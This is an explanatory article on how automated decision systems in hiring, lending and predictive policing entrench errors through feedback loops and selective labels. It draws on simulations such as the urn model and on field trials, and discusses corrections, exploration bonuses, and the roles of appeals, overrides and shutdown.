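# Self-reinforcing automated decision systems: how errors become entrenched, what appeals correct, and where a shutdown path must sit

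## What makes an automated decision system self-reinforcing?

An automated decision system is software that determines, or largely determines, a decision about a person. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to screen job applicants, and public agencies to set how much care or money someone receives. Some systems apply fixed rules written by an official or a programmer. Others use a trained model, a formula that a computer has fitted to records of past cases.

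All of these systems make mistakes, and a mistake can become entrenched, or persist over time, for two different reasons. In a self-reinforcing loop, the system's decisions change its later inputs or training data in ways that strengthen the same decisions. A mistake can also persist because nobody is able or obliged to bring evidence of it to the people who could correct the system. These causes are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. Better training data, for instance, will not correct a fixed rule.

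### From application to record

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million job applications handled between 2018 and 2022 by pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for employers. Each applicant plays 12 or 16 short online games. Software converts the play into features, which are numbers meant to capture traits such as processing speed or willingness to take risks. A model built for the position then turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. The output is "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it. The employer then decides whom to interview and hire. Positions drew 2,404 applications on average, so a person was unlikely to read an application that scored below the threshold.

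Pymetrics trained a model for each client, using the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The score therefore measures how closely an applicant resembles people who already hold the job, which may or may not predict how well the applicant would do it.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pipeline in notation that is useful later. A person has some real quality θ, such as the ability to repay a loan. Nobody can observe θ directly, so the system uses features x, which are imperfect stand-ins for it. A learned function f produces a prediction ŷ = f(x). The decision d is 1 (yes) if ŷ is at or above a threshold, and 0 (no) otherwise. Later, an outcome y becomes visible, such as whether the borrower repaid. Developers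 can then add the pair (x, y) to the data they use to retrain the model.

An automated decision system can become self-reinforcing when its decisions shape the records later used to rebuild it. For example, if an employer rebuilt its hiring model after a few years using data on its staff at that time, many of the positive examples would be people the old model had recommended, and few would be people it had wrongly screened out.

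### Feedback, and the lack of it

In systems analysis, feedback means that the output of a process returns to it as an input. The usual example is a thermostat, which the systems analyst Donella Meadows describes in *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997). It has a goal (the temperature setting), a device that detects departures from the goal, and a response (the furnace). When the room gets too warm, the heating goes off and the temperature falls. This is negative feedback, because the response works against the change. If the thermostat were wired backwards, warmth would turn the heating up and make a slightly warm room hot. This is positive feedback, in which a change leads to further change in the same direction.

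Calling feedback "positive" or "negative" does not mean it is good or bad, although writers on machine learning often use the words that way, as Pagan and colleagues complain. Positive feedback does not always grow without limit. The miswired furnace has a maximum output, so the room will settle at some unpleasantly high temperature. Negative feedback can oscillate, as Meadows found in a London hotel where the shower took a minute to respond to the taps and swung between hot and cold. For decisions about people, where a loop ends up is usually more informative than its sign.

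Critics often fault the same automated systems both for having no feedback and for being caught in feedback loops, two criticisms that seem to contradict each other. In *Weapons of math destruction*, O'Neil (2016) makes both within a page. Her example is the teacher scoring system in Washington, D.C., in which an algorithm's estimate of a teacher's effect on test results made up half of the evaluation. The district dismissed 206 teachers for low scores after the 2010–11 school year, including one whose principal and pupils' parents had praised her work. The district could not tell whether it had dismissed the right people, but with the low scorers gone, the dismissals themselves looked like proof that the system worked.

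The paradox goes away once we distinguish two senses of "feedback". One is a corrective channel that someone designs to carry evidence of error back to the people who can change the system, such as appeals, random audits or checks on outcomes. The other is a causal path through the world, which needs no designer. Even without any corrective channel, a system's decisions can change facts about people that the system later uses as inputs.

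O'Neil's other example shows this more clearly than the teacher case. Some employers use credit scores to judge applicants. A person with a low score struggles to find work, falls behind on bills as a result, and ends up with an even lower score. Nobody designed that loop, and the employers never find out which good workers they turned down. The teacher case is a loop only in a weaker sense, because O'Neil doesn't describe the dismissals lowering anyone's later scores. It is better understood as an error that the people who ran the system had no way to learn of.

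### Five routes by which a decision returns

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on the subject and sorted the loops by the part of the pipeline that a decision alters.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system next time | Speakers with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and its later data come mostly from native speakers |
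| Individual | The person's real characteristics (θ) | A news feed shifts the political opinions of its readers |
| Feature | The measurements of the person (x) | A borrower repays a loan, and the credit score goes up |
| Outcome | The result that the system tries to predict (y) | A lender charges a "risky" borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | A lender learns about repayment only from the people it lent to |

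An outcome loop closes only if somebody reuses the altered outcome, for example in retraining. Retraining alone does not create a model loop. If new cases enter the dataset whatever the decision was, the model learns from past cases, but its decisions don't affect which cases it learns from.

Several feedback loops can operate at once. A lending decision can change a borrower's finances, credit score and chance of default, as well as who applies next year. People may also react deliberately, for instance by opening extra credit lines that raise their score without making them better able to repay. Pagan and colleagues call such cases adversarial.

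The outcome loop is the clearest case of performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. The change can make the prediction look either right or wrong. Fybish and Susnjak (2026) contrast two hospital models in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. A forecast that a patient will probably die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies and the forecast looks accurate. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted may prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission, and the forecast then looks wrong. The recorded outcome doesn't show how good the prediction was in either case.

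Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can "perpetuate, reinforce, or even reduce" bias, and they illustrate the range with a simulated online platform. The platform has 1,000 users in two groups, and its model recommends an item to anyone whose predicted interest exceeds 0.5.

In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to resemble those who remained. The group with less interest in the item on average shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and then stayed there. The two groups had started out almost equal in size, so the loop itself produced the imbalance. The feature loop instead reduced an initial error. The platform began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but users' clicks kept supplying accurate new information, and the underestimate had almost vanished after 50,000 steps. In the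 model loop, prediction error soon fell to near zero for the more interested group. It stayed large much longer for the other group, and eventually fell only because noise in the data pushed a few of its members over the threshold, where the system could observe them. In the outcome loop, predictions drifted away from users' true interest and settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

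This is a toy model of a recommender, and its results follow from its assumptions. For example, the feature loop would have repaired little if the new information had also been skewed. But the simulation is enough to refute the common assumption that a loop must amplify.

### Amplification and persistence

A statistical error is a difference between the prediction and the truth, as when a model predicts default for someone who would have repaid. Some error is unavoidable. Bias between groups is a systematic difference in how a system treats or misjudges them, and measurements of it can depend on whether results are pooled or examined separately. Across all the pymetrics applications, the models recommended 58.3% of White and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position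 separately, as those guidelines require, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin in 10.6% of positions. A gap in selection rates is a reason to check the decisions, but it does not prove that any single one was wrong.

Amplification means that a gap grows. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English learners' answers, measures it as the gap between groups in the model's predictions minus the gap in its training data. If human graders gave one group high marks 10 percentage points more often than the other, and the model does so 15 points more often, the amplification is 5 points. This can happen in a single round of training, without a feedback loop, because the data contain few examples from one group.

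Suppose each round of a feedback loop multiplies an error or gap by a factor g. The error grows if g is above 1, persists if g equals 1, and shrinks if g is between 0 and 1. After twelve rounds, an error of 5 points grows to nearly 16 with g = 1.1, remains 5 with g = 1, and drops to about 0.3 with g = 0.8. In real systems, g varies over time. In simulations of predictive policing in Baltimore, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that amplification could subside for a while and then intensify again. A single audit cannot reveal g because it measures the error on only one date. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) makes this criticism of many fairness audits.

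Persistence sounds like the milder problem, but it need not be. An error that never grows still harms new people in every round.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an agency writes a benefits formula that leaves out night care, and never retrains it. Everyone who needs night care receives ten hours a week too few, and the shortfall is still ten hours the next year. The error persists but does not grow, and it will remain until somebody rewrites the formula, however much new data the agency collects.

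A fixed formula can still be part of a feedback loop. If it uses last year's spending on a person to estimate need, a low award leads to low spending, which leads to another low award. Baumann cites a widely used American health care algorithm that directed too little help to Black patients because it treated costs as a measure of need. The European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, requires developers to limit feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. This duty does not cover a formula that never learns, even if its past awards affect its inputs.

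Whether a bank's credit model reinforces its own errors depends less on how often the bank retrains it than on which records the bank uses. If the records cover only approved borrowers, the bank gets no evidence about good applicants it refused (the problem of selective labels), and it can keep wrongly rejecting them however many times it retrains the model. If the bank also charges higher interest to people with low scores, those rates will contribute to some of the defaults in its data. Meanwhile, borrowers who repay see their scores rise, which may correct an earlier underestimate. One model can therefore contain some feedback loops that reinforce errors and others that correct them, and only measurement over several rounds of retraining will show which dominate.

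The last case, a biased office with no software, is not an automated decision system, but it fits the definitions of bias, amplification and persistence. A manager who distrusts a group may give its members the dullest work, then read their thin records as confirmation. One plausible difference with automation is that mistakes stop being independent of one another. Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, and found that the number of applicants whom every firm rejected was about what independent decisions would produce. In the pymetrics data, the number was higher than independent decisions would produce. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got ten negative recommendations. Some employers shared a model, and pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could affect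 a person's applications to several firms.

The comparison does not cleanly separate human decisions from automated ones, because the firms' decision processes were not observable in the earlier study, and some firms may have used software. Rejection by many employers at once is also not a feedback loop, but it removes an accidental safeguard, which is a person's usual chance to try elsewhere after one office misjudges them.

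### Appeal, override and shutdown

People can intervene through an appeal, an override or a shutdown. In an appeal, the affected person asks someone with the power to change the decision to reconsider it. This changes one decision, and only if the person knows about it and asks. An override lets an official or operator replace the system's output in a single case without a request. Australia's aged-care assessors lost this power over their assessment algorithm. A shutdown stops all of the system's decisions, including those that nobody has questioned yet.

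European law draws part of this distinction. *Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output in any particular situation. A separate clause requires that they be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. Someone may have one of these powers without the other. For example, a caseworker may be free to correct every file but have no authority to stop the software that produces them.

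An appeal or an override changes the decision d for one person but not the features, the function f or the threshold. The next applicant with the same features will get the same wrong answer unless someone passes the correction on to the people who maintain the system. A shutdown prevents that next wrong answer, but it needs a fallback process to make decisions in the meantime. The shutdown also leaves every earlier decision in force until someone reopens it.

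## How can a system create the evidence that confirms it?

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where crimes will happen next, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols. Officers notice more offenses where they patrol than elsewhere, and those offenses go into the data behind the next forecast. This is mainly a model loop in Pagan and colleagues' classification, because the decision affects which cases enter the training data.

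Police records contain incidents that officers discover on patrol and incidents that victims or witnesses report. Only the discovered incidents depend directly on where police go, so the simplest case to begin with is a force that records only discovered incidents.

### The urn model

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled the loop as an urn of colored balls, a standard device in probability theory. Imagine a force with one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds one ball for every recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each day has four steps:

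1. Draw a ball at random. The chance of red equals A's share of the records.
2. Put the ball back and send the officer to the district of that color.
3. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in district A, or λ_B in district B. These are the true crime rates.
4. If the officer finds a crime, add one more ball of that district's color.

The model assumes, in the police's favor, that the officer is equally observant in both districts and discovers crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues judge the outcome by whether each district's share of the patrols matches its share of the crime.

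Suppose first that the two districts have equal crime rates, but the records start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, perhaps because the police used to patrol A more. The right split of patrols is 50/50, but the officer goes to A on 60% of days. Since the rates are equal, about 60% of the new records also come from A. If A has a share s of N records, its expected share after one more record is (sN + s)/(N + 1), which equals s. In the terms of the previous section, g equals 1, and the error persists on average without growing.

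In any single run, A's share drifts by chance. The drift slows as records accumulate, because each new ball changes the shares less, and eventually the share settles. The final share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. With starting counts of 60 and 40, A's final share is between 50% and 70% in about 95% of runs. With 6 and 4, the average is still 60%, but the results vary much more, and A ends up with less than half of the patrols in about a quarter of runs. The final split depends on the old records and early luck, and it contains no information about crime, however many years of data the force collects.

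Now let the true rates differ, with λ_A = 0.12 and λ_B = 0.10. The right share for A is 0.12/0.22, or about 54.5%. The chance that the next record comes from A is

sλ_A / (sλ_A + (1 − s)λ_B).

When A has 60% of the records, its share of new records is 0.072/(0.072 + 0.040), or 64.3%. The new records raise A's overall share above 60%, which sends more patrols to A and raises its share again. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points, and its last column applies a correction derived in the next part.

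| A's current share of records | Chance that the next record is from A: equal rates | Rates of 0.12 and 0.10 | Rates of 0.12 and 0.10, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 44.4% | 54.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.3% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 91.5% | 54.5% |

With unequal rates and no correction, the chance that the next record comes from A is always higher than A's current share of the records, so that share keeps rising toward 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens with probability 1 however small the difference in rates, for instance with 10% and 11%, even if B starts with more records. The patrols therefore end up in the district with more crime despite the historical bias, but the allocation is out of proportion, since A has 20% more crime than B and gets all of the police.

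The proof concerns the long run, which can take a very long time to reach. If each district starts with 50 records and we ignore chance, A's share passes the correct 54.5% when the total reaches about 270 records, 60% at about 950, and 75% at nearly 50,000. The share changes faster in a system that discards old records, because new ones then make up more of the total. Real systems often discard old records because last month's burglaries are reasonably considered more informative than those of ten years ago.

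### Correcting the records

The number of crimes that officers discover in a district reflects both the crime rate and the number of visits. If police spend nine days in A for every day in B, equal crime rates will produce nine discoveries in A for every one in B. The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard discoveries more often in the district that gets more patrols. When A's share of patrols is s, the force keeps a discovery in A with probability 1 − s and a discovery in B with probability s. On any given day, the chances of adding a record are then

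- for A: s × λ_A × (1 − s)
- for B: (1 − s) × λ_B × s

The factor s(1 − s) appears in both lines, so it cancels when we compare them. The next record comes from A with probability λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B) = 0.12/0.22, about 55%, whatever the current share is. With 90% of patrols in A, for example, the two chances are 0.0108 and 0.0090, still a ratio of 12 to 10. New records gradually dilute the old ones, and the patrols settle at the right split.

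This method filters the data going into the software, so a department could use it without access to the vendor's code. But with these rates, the filter discards half of all discoveries when patrols are evenly split and more than 80% when the split is 90/10. A department could instead keep every discovery and weight it in inverse proportion to the patrol share, as survey statisticians do with oversampled groups. Sending the officer to a district at random would also remove the feedback. Random checks like this can trigger a shutdown, as discussed later.

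Neither filtering nor weighting can recover crimes from a district that officers never visit. Both also assume officers are equally observant everywhere. If they stop and search more people in A, they will find more crime there per visit, and the corrected model will count the extra finds as extra crime.

### Crimes that residents report

Reports come in from both districts every day, wherever the officer is. Records from B therefore keep accumulating even when the police neglect it, and A can never receive all the patrols. But the officer's discoveries still add extra records for the district visited, so the loop does not go away entirely.

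The size of the effect depends on how much weight residents' reports carry relative to police discoveries. With rates of 0.12 and 0.10 again, and assuming residents report crime accurately, A's share settles at 56.8% instead of the correct 54.5% if reports and discoveries have equal weight. If reports have only a tenth of the total weight, it settles at 71%. Ensign and colleagues conclude that the distortion disappears only when the force ignores discoveries or when the districts have similar crime rates, and they point out that a forecast is of little use in the second case.

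For some crimes the distortion should be tiny. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) states that around 80% of recorded reports come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. With a weight of 6% on discoveries, the urn settles within half a percentage point of the right answer. Burglary and car theft are probably close to this case, but drug possession is not, because it usually has no victim to call the police.

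Reports also contain errors. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but residents of A report 40% of it and residents of B only 20%, perhaps because they trust the police less. The records will show twice as much crime in A. This error persists even without a feedback loop, and filtering the discoveries does not correct it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* describes a simulation of Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues isolated this error. They generated artificial crimes, removed some according to each district's actual reporting rate, and trained two models on the rest. Both models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims seldom report, regardless of how much crime those districts had.

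Finding such gaps in real data is hard because nobody has a complete list of crimes to compare the records with. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) instead compares each area's reporting profile with those of areas that have similar crime patterns. An unusual profile is a reason to investigate, but it does not show how much crime is missing from the records.

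### Simulations of Oakland, Baltimore and invented cities

*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) is the best-known attempt to get around the missing list. Lum and Isaac studied drug crime in Oakland, California, because health surveys estimate drug use without relying on the police. They built a synthetic population, which Whitcher explains in *Quantifying Injustice* as a set of invented people with the same mix of age, sex, race, income and home location as the real city. They then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how likely each invented person was to use drugs.

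The two pictures of the city were very different. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of Oakland. Lum and Isaac fed the police records into the published algorithm of PredPol, then one of the largest vendors of such software, and produced a forecast for every day of 2011. PredPol adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Its predicted crime rate for a small square of the city is

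λ(t) = μ + Σ θωe^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μ is the square's long-run rate and each tᵢ is the time of a past crime there. Every recorded crime adds a boost of size θω, which fades at speed ω. The formula cannot distinguish an increase in crime from an increase in patrols.

Under these forecasts, police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The algorithm was only reproducing a skew already in the records, without feedback. To test the effect of feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police, and included the extra crimes in the data for later days. The gap between the predicted rates for targeted and untargeted squares then widened over the year.

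Ensign and colleagues tested their correction on the same Oakland data, using the two regions with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379). Estimated drug use implied that the top region should get 56.7% of the patrols, but the uncorrected urn model converged on sending every patrol there. PredPol's own algorithm, retrained each day on the previous 180 days of data, fluctuated wildly from run to run. With the correction, both moved toward 56.7%, though PredPol's forecasts were still noisy.

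PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. A company representative told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a fair objection to treating the Oakland results as a description of PredPol's customers. But the company also concedes part of the Oakland study's argument, that selective enforcement can skew the records a forecast relies on. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that the argument applies to any records that cover some neighborhoods better than others, including reports from residents. The urn model supports only part of that reply. Uneven reporting makes the forecasts wrong, but without many discoveries, little makes them progressively worse.

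In the urn, the patrols at least end up where there is more crime. *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), showed that patrols can also concentrate in a neighborhood with no more crime than the other. Its first simulation had two neighborhoods with equal crime rates and started with 80% of the patrols in one of them. When the patrols followed the recorded shares, as in the urn, the split stayed at 80/20. When a basic machine learning model called naive Bayes made the forecasts, that neighborhood had every patrol after about 40 weeks. Naive Bayes sent all the patrols to one neighborhood even from an equal start. Chance decided which one, and each neighborhood ended up with all the patrols in five of ten runs. Some runs took 75 weeks to reach that point, and one took more than 400.

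FRA then varied how police learned of crimes. When two neighborhoods had nearly equal crime, but residents of the one with slightly less reported more than twice as large a share of it, most patrols went there. Without any reports, patrols could also converge on the neighborhood where crimes were easier to see (street dealing rather than fraud, for example), even if it had less crime overall.

A second simulation used 25 neighborhoods, an earthquake-style model, and a rule that sent most patrols to the five neighborhoods with the highest forecasts. All 25 had the same true crime rate, but the historical records gave five of them 50% more crime. After 365 simulated days, the forecasts for those five had risen and those for the other 20 had fallen, and the pattern lasted through the second year. FRA also ran the model on records that matched true crime exactly, and it still exaggerated the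 differences within a year, so cleaning up the historical data is not enough. Limiting extreme forecasts, known as regularization, worked better.

Dropping the software may not be enough either, because police have long used simpler maps of recent crime to choose "hot spots". *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* compared PredPol's algorithm with such maps over 300 simulated days in Baltimore, under eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting. Both methods produced feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes on average in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some settings the extra patrols went to White neighborhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

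These simulations show that a loop follows from certain assumptions, but they cannot show how strong it is in a real police department. That depends on how many more crimes officers record when they visit a place more often, which the researchers had to guess. Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20% more crimes. FRA assumed that a visit makes detection five times as likely. The Baltimore study gave each officer in a neighborhood a 50% chance of detecting each crime. The simulated officers also follow every forecast, whereas real officers have other calls to answer and their own ideas about where to go.

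### Field evidence

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analyzes the most direct test of whether forecasts change who gets arrested, a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. Random assignment determined whether PredPol's algorithm or a human crime analyst chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which had chosen them.

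The ethnic mix of arrests barely differed between the analyst's days and the algorithm's days. In the Southwest division, Black people made up 66% of the Black, Latino and white people arrested on the analyst's days and 67% on the algorithm's days. If the choice of map had no effect, differences at least this large across all three divisions would arise by chance about 70% of the time. Total arrests inside the target boxes rose from 169 on the analyst's days to 326 on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had also picked boxes with much more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

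This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make the mix of arrests much worse than the analysts' maps did, but it provides little evidence about feedback loops. The algorithm's inputs were burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims mostly report themselves, so the urn model would also predict a weak loop. The two kinds of day were interspersed within the same divisions, so any effect of patrols on the crime records could carry over between them. And if the analysts' maps were already biased, an equally biased algorithm would pass the test. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with, and that "pessimism may be warranted" if the inputs change to arrests or to offenses that police have discretion over. The published version of the paper discloses that Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and served as directors.

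Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, came closer to measuring how a patrol affects the records. In November 2019, an unnamed US city of over a million people added two types of burglary to PredPol's inputs, which changed the boxes that officers were told to patrol. The software kept calculating boxes from the old inputs but showed them to no one. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had been told to patrol with similar boxes they had not been shown.

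Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per thousand boxes per shift, or roughly 30%. If patrols prevent burglaries, fewer are recorded, the forecast falls and the patrols move elsewhere. The urn model leaves out this negative feedback. Traffic incidents, which police mostly find for themselves, rose by about 0.8 per thousand, although this estimate was only marginally significant. The accompanying arrests were disproportionately of Black people. The software in this city did not use traffic incidents as an input, so they did not feed back into its forecasts, but they could in a city that used them. Calls about gunshots were an input, and they roughly doubled in patrolled boxes, perhaps because officers heard shots or residents called more readily with police nearby.

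Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. This seems the best reading of the field evidence, but that evidence has gaps. The city did not track its patrol cars, so the study measures the effect of telling officers to patrol, not of the patrols themselves. Elsewhere, too, it is often unclear whether officers followed the forecasts. When reporters from The Markup (2021) and Gizmodo investigated PredPol's predictions, few police departments answered questions about this, and those that did either could not recall or said that the predictions had led to no arrests. Ratcliffe and colleagues (2020), in *The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment*, found less property crime where marked cars patrolled the predicted areas, but these areas were so small that they contained too few crimes for much statistical power.

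Police presence is uneven with or without forecasts. In *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence*, Chen, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tracked the phones of nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large US cities. Officers spent 0.36% more time in a neighborhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents, and a disparity remained after they controlled for crime-driven demand for policing. The study does not test forecasting software, but it suggests that the skewed starting records in the urn example are realistic, at least for crimes that police discover themselves.

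### Use in 2025 and 2026

Police still use place-based forecasting, but the evidence on how widely is patchy. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (February 2026) reports that Baltimore police have used predictive tools since around 2018 without first evaluating how they might perform there over the long term. The Netherlands was the first country to adopt such a system nationwide. Its software, CAS, rates 125-by-125-meter squares for crime risk, and Dutch police were still using it when FRA reported in 2022.

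Outsiders can rarely test these products. FRA found that trade secrecy prevents researchers from examining commercial algorithms, and that EU countries seldom publish crime data detailed enough to simulate them. A police department has both the software and the records, and could measure the feedback loop by logging where its patrols go and whether each crime was discovered by police or reported to them. It also needs both pieces of information to apply Ensign and colleagues' correction.

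## Why does a system that rejects people not learn of its wrongful rejections?

A lender's repayment records cover only the people it approved, so they don't show which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. This problem, called selective labels, also affects employers, who see the work only of people they hire, and parole boards, which can observe reoffending only among the people they release. Police who neglect a district have another source of information, because its residents can still report crimes.

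### A wrong estimate that no data can change

Suppose 80% of the people in some group would repay a loan, but a bank's model estimates 60%. The bank approves only applicants whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 70%, so it rejects everyone in the group and collects no repayment records from them. Each time the bank retrains the model, the estimate stays at 60% because all the new records come from other groups.

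The bank would correct the opposite mistake. If it estimated that 80% of applicants would repay when the true figure was 60%, it would lend, see about 40 of every 100 loans default, and lower its estimate. Its accounts show losses from wrongful approvals but nothing from wrongful rejections. If the bank checked the model against its own records, it could find the model very accurate, because the records leave out the people the model wrongly rejected.

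The low estimate can arise by chance, without prejudice. If the bank starts by making ten loans to the group and the true repayment rate is 80%, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer borrowers repay. After such a result, the bank would stop lending to the group and never make the loans that could have raised its estimate.

One remedy is to approve some applicants at random. If the bank lends to 20 people from the group, about 16 will repay and 4 will default. If the true repayment rate were 60%, 16 or more would repay only about 5% of the time, so the result casts serious doubt on the estimate. But 20 loans are too few to show that the group clears the 70% threshold, because a group that repays at exactly 70% would do at least as well about 24% of the time. With 80 repayments from 100 loans, that chance drops to about 2%.

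Income from repaid loans offsets at least some of the losses from defaults. Suppose the bank earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, so it breaks even when 70% of loans are repaid. If the 60% estimate is right, 20 random loans will lose $2,000 on average. If the true rate is 80%, they will make $2,000 on average, and the bank could repeat that gain with later batches for years, while it would take the loss only once.

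### Learning from one-sided feedback

*Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) analyzes this situation mathematically as one-sided feedback. Each applicant has features x and a true expected value μ(xᵀβ*), where β* is a list of unknown weights and μ is a known increasing function. The right decision is to accept everyone whose true expected value exceeds a cutoff c. The loss from a wrong decision is the difference between that value and c. If an employee costs $50,000, then c is $50,000, so refusing someone who would bring in $60,000 loses $10,000, and hiring someone who would bring in $45,000 loses $5,000.

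Jiang and colleagues prove that a greedy learner, which re-estimates its weights after every round and accepts everyone who scores above the cutoff, may never correct itself. In their example, a tenth of applicants belong to a type that shares no features with the rest, so other people's outcomes carry no information about them. The type's true value is slightly above the cutoff, but the learner starts with only n outcomes from this type, and chance variation in them can put its estimate below the cutoff. In the simplest version, with a linear model and a true value 1/√n above the cutoff (in units where the noise has a standard deviation of 1), this happens 16% of the time. The learner then accepts nobody of that type, so it gets no new outcomes that could correct the estimate, and the total loss grows in proportion to the number of applicants.

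The theorem covers only types close to the cutoff, and how close depends on how much starting data there is. With 4 initial outcomes the gap can be up to half a standard deviation, but with 100 it can be only up to a tenth. Groups with little history are therefore most at risk.

A lender could instead approve everyone for a trial period and then freeze the model. This avoids the trap, but it learns slowly. Under the bounds that Jiang and colleagues prove, halving the average loss takes about eight times as many applicants with a trial period and about four times as many with their own method, which adds a bonus for uncertainty. It accepts an applicant if

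μ(xᵀβ) − c + ρ√(xᵀA⁻¹x) > 0,

where β is the current estimate of the weights, A summarizes the features of everyone with a known outcome, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. For a group that shares no features with others and has n known outcomes, the square root equals 1/√n. Take ρ = 1 and suppose the bank's 60% estimate rests on 25 old loans. The bonus is then 20 percentage points, which lifts the group's score to 80%, and the bank lends. If the true rate is 80%, the estimate itself will eventually pass 70%. If the true rate really is 60%, the bonus shrinks to 10 points once the bank has 100 outcomes, and the lending stops.

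The researchers tested the method on ten public datasets. They trained a first model on 5% of the cases and presented the rest as a stream, revealing an outcome only if the case was accepted. On German credit data, with a logistic model and a cutoff that half the applicants missed, the total loss was 35.7 for the greedy learner and 20.3 with the uncertainty bonus. Giving every applicant the same bonus reduced the loss to 23.2, but occasional random acceptances reduced it only to 33.6, probably because many of them offered little new information. On a bank's marketing data with the same cutoff, the uncertainty bonus made almost no difference with a logistic model but cut the loss by more than half with a linear one. The researchers tuned each method for its best result on each dataset, which a real lender could not do in advance.

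### Exploration in hiring

Exploration means choosing people partly to learn about them, and exploitation means choosing whoever looks best on current evidence. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) compared the two as ways to choose whom to interview, using 88,666 applications that a Fortune 500 company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company's recruiters reject 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and 90% of the interviews that follow do not lead to a hire. The study Li, Raymond and Bergman conducted counts an interview as successful if the company hires the person.

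The researchers trained two algorithms on the outcomes of interviews from 2016 and 2017. The ordinary algorithm ranked applicants by their predicted chance of getting the job. The exploring algorithm ranked them by an optimistic estimate of that chance, which included a bonus for applicants whose features were unusual in the training data. Both algorithms then worked through the later applications in batches of 100, were retrained after each batch, and selected as many people as the recruiters had.

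| Who selected the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The exploring algorithm had no diversity target. Black and Hispanic applicants made up only 13% of the pool, and their profiles received slightly larger bonuses on average.

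The algorithms' hire rates are estimates because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms selected. Li and colleagues dealt with these missing outcomes in several ways, starting with a comparison among the applicants the company did interview. In this group, applicants with high scores from either algorithm got the job more often, while those who most resembled the recruiters' usual choices did not. But this comparison leaves out the applicants recruiters turned away, and recruiters might still have been good at weeding out hopeless ones.

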